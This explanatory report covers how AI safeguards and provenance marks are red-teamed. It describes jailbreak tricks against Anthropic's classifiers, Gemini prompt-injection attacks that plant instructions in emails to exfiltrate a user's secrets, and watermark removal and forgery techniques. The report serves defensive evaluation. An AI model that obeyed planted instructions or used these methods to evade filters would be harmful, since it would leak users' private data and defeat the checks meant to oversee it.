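In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards for a week. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in order. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Another's was borderline because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself. The other two used methods that Anthropic didn't count as universal. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

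The defence held for five days before it gave way, but Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the more determined attackers may have started late.

The success rate also depends on who counts as a participant. Anthropic's headline figures of 339 people and about 3,700 hours include only people who had passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The share who cleared every level is 1.2 per cent of the smaller group, or 0.03 per cent of everyone who tried. The smaller group is the better guide to how skilled attackers would do. For a weapons safeguard, though, the share matters less than the fact that one person succeeded, because that person could post the method online.

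The bounty hadn't ruled out a rate of one discovery per 1,600 hours. At that rate, the challenge's 3,700 hours would produce about two universal jailbreaks, and the public found one. This comparison is rough because the questions and rules differed, but the second group of attackers need not have been much better than the first, since the bounty was too small to rule out such a discovery.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that keep setting off the filters and fix the weaknesses it found. The grader, a version of Claude, declined to grade about 1 per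 cent of submissions, rising to 10 per cent on one question, and most participants just ran it again when this happened.

### The redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded after further attacks exposed two weaknesses in its old system. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, so that the request never reached the input filter whole. They could also get the model to answer in substitute terms that made sense only alongside the question, which the output filter did not receive. Both attacks exploited the assumption that each filter could judge its own half of the conversation separately.

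Such tricks make the model less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker, because it has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but 32 per cent under one attack of this kind and 49 per cent under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues still expected attackers to find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

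The developers' remedy was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer together with the question. It used 50 per cent more compute than the two old filters, so they next put a lighter filter in front of it. The lighter filter screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

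In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes internally while it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system then combines the two stages' scores.

Red-teamers attacked each version. In the table below, a jailbreak is serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Computing power is relative to the old filters.

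| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

(The old filters refuse less here than in 2025 because the researchers had rebuilt them with different thresholds.)

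Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, down from nearly 24 per cent. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the final version refused about 500 requests in a million.

The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. If it were as easy to break as the old one, and the 14 discoveries had fallen at random across all the attempts on the two systems, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that the final version had at most one of them. The corresponding chance for the exchange classifier, which had two discoveries, is about 25 per cent. The counts are also hard to compare because the systems guarded different models and the bounty's payments and questions changed along the way. They don't establish an improvement on their own, though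 the redesign closed two known holes, which is a good reason to expect one.

Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,736 hours, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible with as many as one every 580 hours. This is a weaker guarantee than the one for the 2025 prototype, only because people spent less time attacking the final version.

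### Google DeepMind and planted instructions

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that can read and send email or edit a calendar. In each test case, the assistant's conversation with the user contained an invented secret, such as a passport number. The user then asked, for example, for a summary of a meeting invitation that contained planted instructions to pass on the secret. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant issued a working command that sent the correct secret to the attacker.

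A real attacker wouldn't know what the user had been talking about, so one planted text had to work across many conversations. The researchers developed each text on one set of invented conversations and measured it on 500 others. They used three automated methods:

- In Actor-Critic, one model writes the planted text and another suggests improvements, guided by how probable the target model finds the malicious command.
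- Beam Search adds random tokens to the text and keeps those that make the command more probable.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has a language model rewrite the text after seeing only the target's output. It scores each try by how many characters of that output would have to change to give the right command.

All three attacks got an undefended Gemini 2.0 to reveal the passport number in the calendar at least 96 per cent of the time. A highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to develop.

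Shi and colleagues then added eight defences, one at a time. They first tried the texts they had already developed against the undefended model, and afterwards ran the attacks again with each defence switched on, so that the search could adapt to it. This table gives the success rate of the best of the three methods:

| Defence | How it works | Old texts | Re-optimised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Shows the model examples of injections beforehand | 68% | 98% |
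| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77% | 95% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 6% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text with improbable wording | 99.8% | 75% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the model whether it has just been attacked | 44% | 66% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Checks whether the action follows instructions in the untrusted text | 68% | 15% |
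| User-instruction classifier | Checks whether the action fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3% |

Some of the larger changes don't appear in the best method's results. For example, Actor-Critic succeeded against Spotlighting 18 per cent of the time with its old texts and 82 per cent after re-optimisation.

For two of the defences, the re-optimised attack did worse than the old one. Judged by adaptive attacks alone, the retrieved-data classifier seems to stop all but 15 per cent of attacks, but the old texts still got past it 68 per cent of the time. An attacker who has both will use whichever works, so 68 per cent is the figure to report. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search a poor signal without making the model much safer, as happened with the image classifiers whose gradients were useless. Testers should therefore rerun the old attacks alongside the new ones.

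The warning and the user-instruction classifier held up best. Shi and colleagues are cautious about both, because the test involved a single extra action and they probably suit that simple case too well. A warning never to reveal private data would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send her passport number to a hotel.

### Training the model on the attacks

The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 itself to resist prompt injection. They used their attacks to produce thousands of planted texts that worked, paired each with a response that ignored the text and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on the pairs.

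The first check looked excellent. They took 1,799 test cases with texts that they had developed against Gemini 2.0, where 92 per cent had succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 only 18 per cent did. Then they ran the attacks afresh against the new model:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
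| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent, but an attacker needs only one method that works, and TAP still succeeded nearly every time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. On the older model, the warning alone had held it to 10.8 per cent, so in this scenario the one-paragraph warning reduced TAP's success more than the training did.

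### Fresh attackers for every retest

A safeguard that its developer has tuned on a red team's attacks may protect against only those attacks. The Gemini results partly support this concern. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar, and TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on email but only 5 on the calendar. The other two methods' success rates, however, fell at least as much on the calendar as on email, so some of the protection carried over to an unfamiliar tool. The results don't show whether it also carries over to unfamiliar kinds of attack, because Shi and colleagues used the same three methods to seed the training examples and to run the final test. They acknowledge that they can't quantify the protection against other attacks.

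The remedy is to bring in new attackers for every retest. Cunningham and colleagues did a version of this when they compared designs for their probe, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The probe therefore could not simply have memorised those people's habits. But the test replayed old attacks, and none of those red-teamers had been trying to fool a probe. The 1,736 hours of live attacks on the finished system were therefore the more important test.

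New attackers may also try the same methods as earlier ones if they are recruited in the same way. Participants in Anthropic's bounty made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version and found no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is perhaps the most useful result in the paper for anyone planning a retest. A company would do better to look for attackers with different skills and tools than to recruit another hundred people through the same programme.

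Using new attackers makes it harder to compare versions. Suppose an experienced team breaks the first version of a filter in 30 hours, and a new team fails to break the second in the same time. The filter may have improved, or the new team may be worse. To find out, the company can assign the new team at random to the old and new versions without telling them which is which. This takes more testing time, since some of the hours go to a system the company already knows is weak. The experienced team is still valuable for finding holes because it knows where the last ones were.

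A team of attackers no longer provides a fresh test once the company has trained its safeguards on the attacks the team found. A company that retests every few months therefore has to keep recruiting new teams, and should hold back some of each team's attacks from training.

### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for this kind of testing. The institute, a government body, has itself tested the safeguards of several leading models.

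1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop harmful answers, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they are good enough, for example from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of this evidence or review it.
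4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in step 1, preferably with outside critics reading the argument.

The developer has to justify its reassessment plan before release, so a company that only promises to think about retesting later hasn't followed the guidance. However, the institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. No test could confirm that until the developer adds an attacker budget to the requirement.

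*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how such evidence might support a decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer in the example argues that the expected harm from misuse stays below a set threshold. Specialists draw up a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer plots the hours each red-teamer spent against the number of requests fulfilled. The plot resembles a cost-to-break curve, but counts harmful answers obtained instead of successful campaigns.

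The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards it tested separately, such as account bans. Suppose a red-teamer needs 30 hours and sets off the filter twice an hour. If the developer bans an account after ten alarms, she would use up six accounts. The developer has to estimate how much that would slow down a real attacker, who may be able to buy accounts cheaply.

Last, the developer fits a smooth trend through the curves and extends it. This extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. In Anthropic's public challenge, nobody had cleared every level by the fifth day, so a trend fitted to that count would have stayed at zero, but four people cleared every level in the next two days. A developer can extend the trend slightly beyond the hours it tested, but the further it does so, the more the forecast depends on no attacker finding a better method.

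### From filters to watermarks

Much of this practice also applies to watermarks, including rerunning old attacks alongside new ones. Developers train a watermark on a set of distortions, much as Google DeepMind trained Gemini on a set of attacks, so the final test needs distortions and attackers that the training never included.

After release, a company that can patch its filter within days also has a fair chance of learning about a new jailbreak early. The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, a jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find requires more than 3,000 requests to the company's servers. Many of those requests will trigger the filter before one gets through, and someone who reads the logs can notice them.

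An attacker can work on removing a watermark entirely on her own computer, using a stand-in for the company's detector. The company's logs record only that she generated a picture, as millions of other customers did. If she succeeds, the company's detector will not flag the altered picture, just as it would not flag an ordinary photograph.

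## Testing image watermarks and signed metadata

A provider can't detect an attack on an image watermark from its logs, so it has to look for weaknesses itself. Google DeepMind's October 2025 paper on SynthID-Image gives an unusually full account of how a provider does this. Gowal and colleagues describe tests against both everyday edits and deliberate attacks, but they publish figures only for the edits.

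### Thirty everyday edits

The researchers included an edit if people could easily make it with a phone or a social media app and the result still looked decent and showed the same thing. Human raters helped decide how strong each edit could be. This produced 30 edits in six groups. The researchers applied them to 10,000 photographs marked with SynthID-O, the version for partners, and did the same with seven other watermarks. This table shows the share of marked images that four of the detectors still flagged when each edit was at its most severe setting:

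| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal-1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Overlaid text and logos | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reduced quality | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial changes, such as rotation | 100% | 76% | 52% | 16% |
| Combinations | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27% |
| All 30 | 99.7% | 83% | 77% | 67% |

StegaStamp's test results depended heavily on the choice of edits. Without the spatial changes and the combinations of edits, it would have appeared nearly perfect. It also left more visible flaws in its images than any other watermark in the study.

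Reading the hidden message is harder than detecting the watermark. After the most severe combinations, the SynthID-O detector still flagged 98 per cent of images but read only 89 per cent of the message's bits correctly. That is about 14 wrong bits in each 136-bit message before any error correction. A partner would know that the picture was AI-generated, but might not be able to tell which customer had made it.

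The team that built SynthID-O also chose the edits and ran the other watermarks on their default settings, so an independent test might well show a smaller lead. The figures also don't cover the version that marks images in Google's own products.

### What Google tests but doesn't publish

Google's red-teamers attack the watermark themselves. Gowal and colleagues describe three kinds of tool an attacker might use: adversarial examples, an imitation of the watermarking system that the attacker builds to practise on, and regeneration, in which another generative model redraws the image.

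When the red team found a relevant attack, the developers added it to an automated benchmark. The benchmark scores each new version of the watermark for visibility, survival of edits, payload and resistance to attack. The developers need to compare these scores because improving one often worsens another. For example, training the detector to resist computed changes may force the encoder to leave a more visible mark.

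The benchmark stops an old weakness from returning unnoticed. But the Gemini tests showed that replaying old attacks isn't enough, so each new version still needs fresh searches and new attackers.

Google mainly aims to make attacks by outsiders too expensive at scale. This aim doesn't cover a determined attacker who has the trained networks. If a company publishes those networks, removing the watermark becomes so easy that Gowal and colleagues consider removal a less relevant threat and focus on forgery instead.

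The SynthID-Image paper gives no success rate for any of the three kinds of attack, no count of successful forgeries, and no estimate of what an attack costs. It says Google made SynthID-Image robust to weak, ready-made regeneration models, but not how many images kept their watermark or what happened with stronger models. Google has good reason to keep its attack methods private, but it could still publish success rates and budgets, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether attacks really are too expensive.

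### A tailored attack

Outside researchers have published attack results, mostly on watermarks with public code. *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (2023) describes an attacker who practised with a stand-in key and could buy marked images but could not access the detector.

The researchers tried two attacks. One computes a small change for each image. The other adjusts a program that compresses and rebuilds images until the rebuilt images look the same as the originals but no longer carry a readable mark. With less than an hour of computing on one graphics card, detection accuracy fell to 6.3 per cent or less for all five watermarks in the study. The detector was meant to flag about 1 per cent of unmarked images by chance, so the marks had become nearly useless.

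Three of the five watermarks were standard options for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and two were new research designs. One of the new designs requires retraining the whole generator, which can take 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics card. The researchers didn't have the computing resources for that and added the watermark to finished images instead, so their result applies to a simplified version of the design.

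### An attack that needs one picture

*Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a much more limited attacker, who has a single marked image but no original, no access to the detector and no knowledge of the watermark's design. The researchers passed marked images through an ordinary image-recognition network and found that some of its internal signals showed similar faint patterns in different images marked by the same system. Their attack disrupts this pattern to remove a watermark, or transfers it to a clean image to forge one.

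They tested it on seven published watermarks, with 100 photographs for each, and compared it with simple edits and an earlier regeneration attack. The first three columns of figures show how often each method removed the mark:

| Watermark | Best of compression, noise and blur | Regeneration | Leakage attack | Forgery by leakage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMoG | 1% | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| StegaStamp | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
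| CIN | 2% | 1% | 78% | 100% |
| RivaGAN | 15% | 13% | 100% | 18% |
| HiDDeN | 81% | 32% | 77% | 91% |
| DwtDctSvd | 87% | 41% | 95% | not reported |
| DwtDct | 96% | 91% | 96% | not reported |

The new attack removed the first three watermarks in most cases and forged them every time, although all three would have passed a static test with compression, noise and blur almost perfectly. Ba and colleagues report average success rates of 87 per cent for removal and 85 per cent for forgery, though the forgery figures in the table average 82 per cent.

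These results depend on a lenient detector. It flagged an image once about 60 per cent of the hidden bits matched, while chance alone would match half. Suppose the message has 32 bits and the detector requires 20 matches. If the bits of an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, the chance that it passes is

$$\sum_{i=20}^{32}\binom{32}{i}\,0.5^{32} \approx 0.11$$

or about one in nine. To bring that below 0.1 per cent, the detector would have to require 26 matches. A detector that strict would miss more of the attacked images, so the removal rates would be at least as high, but some of the forgeries would fail. A company that wants to know its own risk of forgery has to repeat the attack at the threshold it will actually use.

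The attack had only limited success against Tree-Ring, a watermark that shapes the picture while the generator is making it. Ba and colleagues think such a watermark blends too closely with the content to leave a pattern they can use. But the tailored attack of 2023 defeated five watermarks, including Tree-Ring. A company that tried only the one-picture attack could easily have decided that Tree-Ring was safe.

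### Why redrawing a picture weakens its mark

In a typical regeneration attack, the attacker partly destroys the image, for example by adding noise, then uses a generative model to restore it. The model has learned what pictures usually look like, so it can fill in a believable cheek or cloud from what is left, but it hasn't learned to restore a faint signal that isn't part of a normal picture. The result looks much like the original, but the model has replaced many of the small details that carried the watermark.

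How much of the mark survives depends on where the encoder put it. A mark in the fine texture is likely to disappear. If the mark affects broader features that the model has to keep in order to draw the same scene, more of it should survive. The attacker can destroy more of the image before restoring it, but the picture then drifts further from the original. (Whether any watermark could survive an attacker with unlimited patience is the subject of the impossibility proof by Zhang and colleagues.)

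The regeneration results in the table range from 0 to 91 per cent, so a company can't assume that its watermark will survive or fail. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from a ready-made attack and a lenient detector. A proper test would try several strengths of regeneration and have people judge the image quality at each one. It would also use recent models, because a model that restores images better lets an attacker destroy more of the watermark for the same loss of quality.

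### Why a stronger mark can be easier to forge

A tolerant detector helps a forger who alters a picture with a genuine watermark. Ba and colleagues add that a robust encoder can help a forger who copies the watermark. For the watermark to survive compression and noise, the encoder has to make it stronger or repeat it over more of the image, and both make it easier for outsiders to find.

Their argument comes from information theory. Let $S$ be the strength of the mark, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise it has to survive, and $H$ the amount of information it carries. For the message to get through,

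$$S \ge \sigma\sqrt{2^{2H}-1}$$

(The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its argument needs this direction.) If the message stays the same and the mark has to survive noise twice as strong, the mark must be twice as strong too. At first the encoder can put the extra signal into the features of the picture that hide it best. Once it has used those up, it has to use features where the mark leaves traces.

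Designers face a trade-off between making a watermark robust and making it invisible, but a better design can improve both. In Google's study, SynthID-O was more robust and less visible than the other watermarks. A watermark is easier to forge when it is less closely tied to its image. With PIMoG, StegaStamp and CIN, the pattern from one image worked unchanged on another. With HiDDeN, this succeeded only 15 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 91 per cent when the attack also accounted for the images' content.

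Google trains its encoder to prevent this kind of transfer by penalising marks that the detector would still accept on a different picture. A company can test for it easily, since its engineers can isolate a mark exactly by subtracting the original image from the marked one. If that mark works on unrelated photographs, the company should fix the encoder before release, because it can't recall the marked images afterwards.

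### The dispute of April 2026

In April 2026, a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's AI watermarking system, and to show how to strip its marks from generated images or insert them into other pictures. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed reported for The Verge that Google denied the claim, and her own answer to the headline was "Kind of, but not really."

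According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, the developer had Gemini generate 200 plain black or white images and averaged them to bring out the hidden pattern. An attacker can guess what a plain black image looked like before the encoder changed it, so the image is nearly as useful as a pair of copies with and without the mark. Gowal and colleagues had considered this danger and suggested leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. If the developer's account is correct, Google was still marking at least some of them.

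A pattern found in black squares may be of little use on a portrait, because Google designs the watermark to depend on the image. Testers therefore have to check that the attack works on ordinary images.

Google and the developer disagree less than it first appears. AI Directory quotes Google's statement to The Verge: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". That could be true even if the tool worked on some images. The developer conceded that he had only stopped the detector from finding the watermark, which was still in the image.

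Traces left in the pixels don't matter to a tester if the detector no longer flags the image. Gowal and colleagues describe a detector that can decline to answer when the evidence is unclear. A website that labels only flagged images would treat an image with no clear answer as an ordinary photograph, which is what the attacker wants. A company has to decide before the test whether these non-answers count as successful attacks.

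An independent tester could settle the question with a fairly small experiment. She would generate 1,000 images of ordinary subjects, confirm that the detector flags them, and run the developer's unmodified program on them. She would count how many the detector then flags, clears or declines to judge, and have people rate the damage to the images. As a control, she would add a random pattern of the same strength to another 1,000 marked images. If the detector did just as badly on those, the program would be disrupting the detector without having found the mark.

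To test forgery, she would apply the pattern to 1,000 unmarked photographs. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector should flag about one by accident. If it flagged 30, the developer's claim about forgery would be largely right, even though the program failed on 97 per cent. Google's statement, quoted by AI Directory, concerns only removal, so it wouldn't count against that result.

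Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026) makes the claim in its title but adds that the watermark doesn't solve AI misinformation. A French article with the same headline, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to edits and compression, which agrees with Google's own figures for everyday edits. But this isn't evidence about an attacker who has studied the watermark, so it doesn't settle the April dispute.

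The mark has also worked outside the laboratory. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in hospital that spread on Reddit and X. The mark survived repeated screenshots, and the fact-checking site Snopes used it to expose the fake. Such cases can't show how often the mark fails, because if a hoaxer had removed it, the detector would have found nothing and there would have been no story about SynthID.

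A watermark that stops only some attackers may be good enough for many purposes. In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, the computer scientist Tom Goldstein accepts that sophisticated people will always evade detection but defends watermarks as a form of harm reduction. His colleague Soheil Feizi doubts that they are worth a company's effort. An adaptive test can inform that disagreement by measuring how much skill and money evasion takes.

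### A detector that anyone can use

When Gowal and colleagues wrote their paper, only trusted testers could use Google's verification service. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now check images, video and audio through Gemini, and checks are also available in Search and Chrome. Voss (2026) reports in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that a dedicated SynthID Detector opened worldwide on 7 October 2026 and can show which parts of a partly edited image carry the watermark.

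Public access to Google's watermark detector is useful to journalists, but it also lets an attacker check whether an attempt worked and perhaps see where some of the mark remains. A test that assumes the attacker has no detector no longer covers this situation. Google can limit queries, and the red team should attack under the limits the public will face, including from several accounts at once.

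The invisible watermark also matters more now. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reports that since August users can remove the visible label from their images, while the invisible watermark stays. If an attacker removes the invisible watermark from such an image, viewers have no visible label to fall back on.

### Video and sound

Gowal and colleagues say there is little research on audio and video watermarks, but they expect their advice on threat models to apply there too. Running an image test on single frames isn't enough for video, because an attacker can compare hundreds of similar frames to look for a repeated pattern. Having hundreds of frames to check also gives the detector more chances both to find the mark and to make an error.

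Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unmarked frames, and a website labels a clip as AI-generated if any frame is flagged. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of a false label would be

$$1 - 0.999^{240} \approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true rate would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 0.1 per cent. Testers therefore need to set the threshold on whole clips and keep it for the attacks.

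Tests of video and audio watermarks also need edits that don't exist for still images. For video, these include cutting out a few seconds, changing the speed and filming a screen. For audio, a tester might play the clip through a loudspeaker and record it again, or put music under a voice. An adaptive attacker would then look for the shortest piece of a clip that still serves their purpose, since a shorter piece gives the detector less data.

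### What a signature can prove

Signed metadata fails in other ways. Under the C2PA standard, the signing program computes a short code from the file's content, and any change to the content changes the code. The program puts this code into a record with a statement about where the content came from, and signs the record with a private key. A checker recomputes the code, verifies the signature with the matching public key, and looks up whether the key's owner is on a list of trusted signers.

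Anyone can delete signed metadata, so an adaptive test of removal would waste money. The company should instead run a static test that uploads signed files to the main platforms and counts how many come back with their metadata intact, to learn how often honest users will lose it by accident. Adaptive testers should then focus on making false metadata pass as genuine.

An attacker can defeat signed metadata by getting a trusted system to sign a false statement. A signature proves only that a certain key signed certain content. Suppose a camera can blend a picture from its memory card into a new shot and then signs the result as a photograph. Someone could load an AI-generated picture that way and obtain a valid signature without breaking any cryptography. The flaw would be in the blending feature, which the designers of the signature may never have considered.

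A red team should list every route by which content can reach the signing step, including imports, edits, plug-ins and automated services, and try to get false content signed through each one. For image generators, it should also test whether genuine photographs can be labelled as AI-made. If a user uploads a genuine photograph and asks for a trivial change, the system may watermark and sign the result as AI-made, and the user can then claim that a real event was faked. A record that distinguishes "edited" from "generated" prevents this only if the checker displays the difference.

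Success is much easier to judge when testing signed metadata than when testing a watermark. The attack has succeeded if the tester has a file with a valid signature and a false statement.

### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. Testers should try to extract the key from the device or server that holds it, and check whether an employee or contractor could use it without leaving a trace. An attacker who can send requests to the signing server may be able to get files signed without ever seeing the key.

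The company should also rehearse the theft of a signing key. It announces internally that a test key has leaked, withdraws the key, and measures how long common checking programs take to reject new files signed with it. Some programs may work offline or rarely update their lists of withdrawn keys, so they will keep accepting forgeries.

Withdrawing a key can also harm honest users. If one key signs for a million cameras, withdrawing it casts doubt on every photograph those cameras have taken. Giving each camera its own key limits the damage to one device. With trusted timestamps, a checker can still accept files signed before the theft, as long as the company knows when the theft happened. The rehearsal should test whether old, genuine files still pass.

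### Misleading displays

The last step is to tell a person what the check found. A mistake here can mislead them even if the watermark or signature works, as happened with Google's Gemini in the summer of 2026. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking organisation, noticed that Gemini seemed to repeat its result for the first image or video in a chat when the user uploaded another file and asked about SynthID again. Gemini could therefore report a watermark in a genuine video because an earlier file had one. Google told Lead Stories by 16 July that it had resolved the problem.

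That fault concerned a watermark, but a metadata checker could fail in the same way. Testing one file per session would not have revealed the fault. Testers should mix marked, unmarked and damaged files in one session and check each answer against the file's true status. Outside claims about removing or forging SynthID watermarks may also be invalid if they rely on checks of several files in one chat before the repair.

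A correct answer can still mislead people. They may take "No credentials found" to mean "not AI-generated", or a tick beside a valid signature to mean that the picture is true. The company can test for this by showing the display to ordinary people and asking what they conclude about the picture. A red team can then look for the combination of true statements that leads most people to a false conclusion.

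Checkers will increasingly have two sources to reconcile. PPC Land reports that the European Union's code of practice, which the Commission finalised in July 2026, requires at least two layers of marking for images, audio and video. Testers should prepare files in which the layers disagree:

| Watermark | Signed record | What may have happened | A fair message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Missing | A platform or a person stripped the record | Carries an AI watermark |
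| Found | Valid, says "photograph" | Forged mark, false signing or an AI edit | The two checks conflict |
| Not found | Valid, says "AI-generated" | Damaged or removed mark, or false signing | The signed record says AI-generated |
| Not found | Missing | Nearly anything | No information about origin |

The second row is the hardest to get right. If the checker always accepts the watermark over the signature, a forger can discredit a genuine photograph by adding a mark. If it always accepts the signature, anyone who gets an AI-generated image signed as a photograph can override a working watermark. Showing the conflict is safer, although it partly helps an attacker who only wants to create doubt.

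## Testing text watermarks

A text watermark has far less room for its signal than an image watermark, which can be spread over millions of pixels. A 300-word essay has only about 400 tokens, and at many of them only one word fits. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless released text watermarks in 2026, because European Union law now requires AI providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. OpenAI has published figures on how well its watermark survives simple edits, and outside researchers have attacked the design Anthropic chose.

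### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes an open-source version that works with any language model without changing the model itself. The program holds a small knockout tournament for each new token. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, explains the steps roughly like this:

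1. The program combines a secret key with the most recent text to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed determines the hidden scores that candidate tokens get in each round.
3. The program draws several candidates from the model's normal choices and pairs them off. A likely word can turn up more than once.
4. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score advances. If they tie, the program picks one at random.
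5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token, and the program starts again with a new seed.

Google's own illustration uses four fruits. Suppose the model is about to name one of them, and the seed produces these scores (invented here, with 0 and 1 equally likely):

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lychee | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Papaya | 1 | 1 | 1 |
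| Durian | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program draws eight candidates and pairs them: mango and lychee, mango and papaya, mango and mango, lychee and durian. Lychee, papaya, mango and lychee win the first round. In the second round, papaya beats lychee and mango beats the other lychee. Papaya and mango both score 1 in the final, so the program picks at random, and mango wins.

The detector recalculates the scores for each word in the passage, which for mango are 0, 1 and 1, and averages them all. In text without the watermark, each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is about 0.5. When two different words meet in a tournament, the winner scores 1 unless both scored 0, so winners of such pairs average 0.75. When a word meets itself, the average stays at 0.5. Watermarked text therefore averages between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on how often the paired words differed.

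Averaged over all possible keys, the watermarked model picks each fruit as often as it would without the watermark. With a single key and sentence, though, the odds can be very different.

### The watermark in Claude

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide to supported models in the company's chat and coding products and its developer interface. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

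On 16 November, the company extended the watermark to Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. New University, the student newspaper at the University of California, Irvine, reports that the mark applies only when developers keep the default sampling settings, which control how freely a model picks among likely words. Developers who change these settings get unmarked text even if they aren't trying to avoid the watermark. So a company that reports a detection rate for marked text should also report how much of its output carries the mark.

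Anthropic acknowledges several other limits. The detector does poorly on short passages. Code usually carries a weaker watermark than prose because most of it has to be exact. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in someone's essay, it may choose too few words for the watermark to be detectable, but a translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A flag therefore indicates that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts its own release, has Claude tidy or translate it, and ends up with a watermarked document.

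In its August article, Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to destroy it, but gives no detection rates for either case. As evidence on quality, it reports that Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings.

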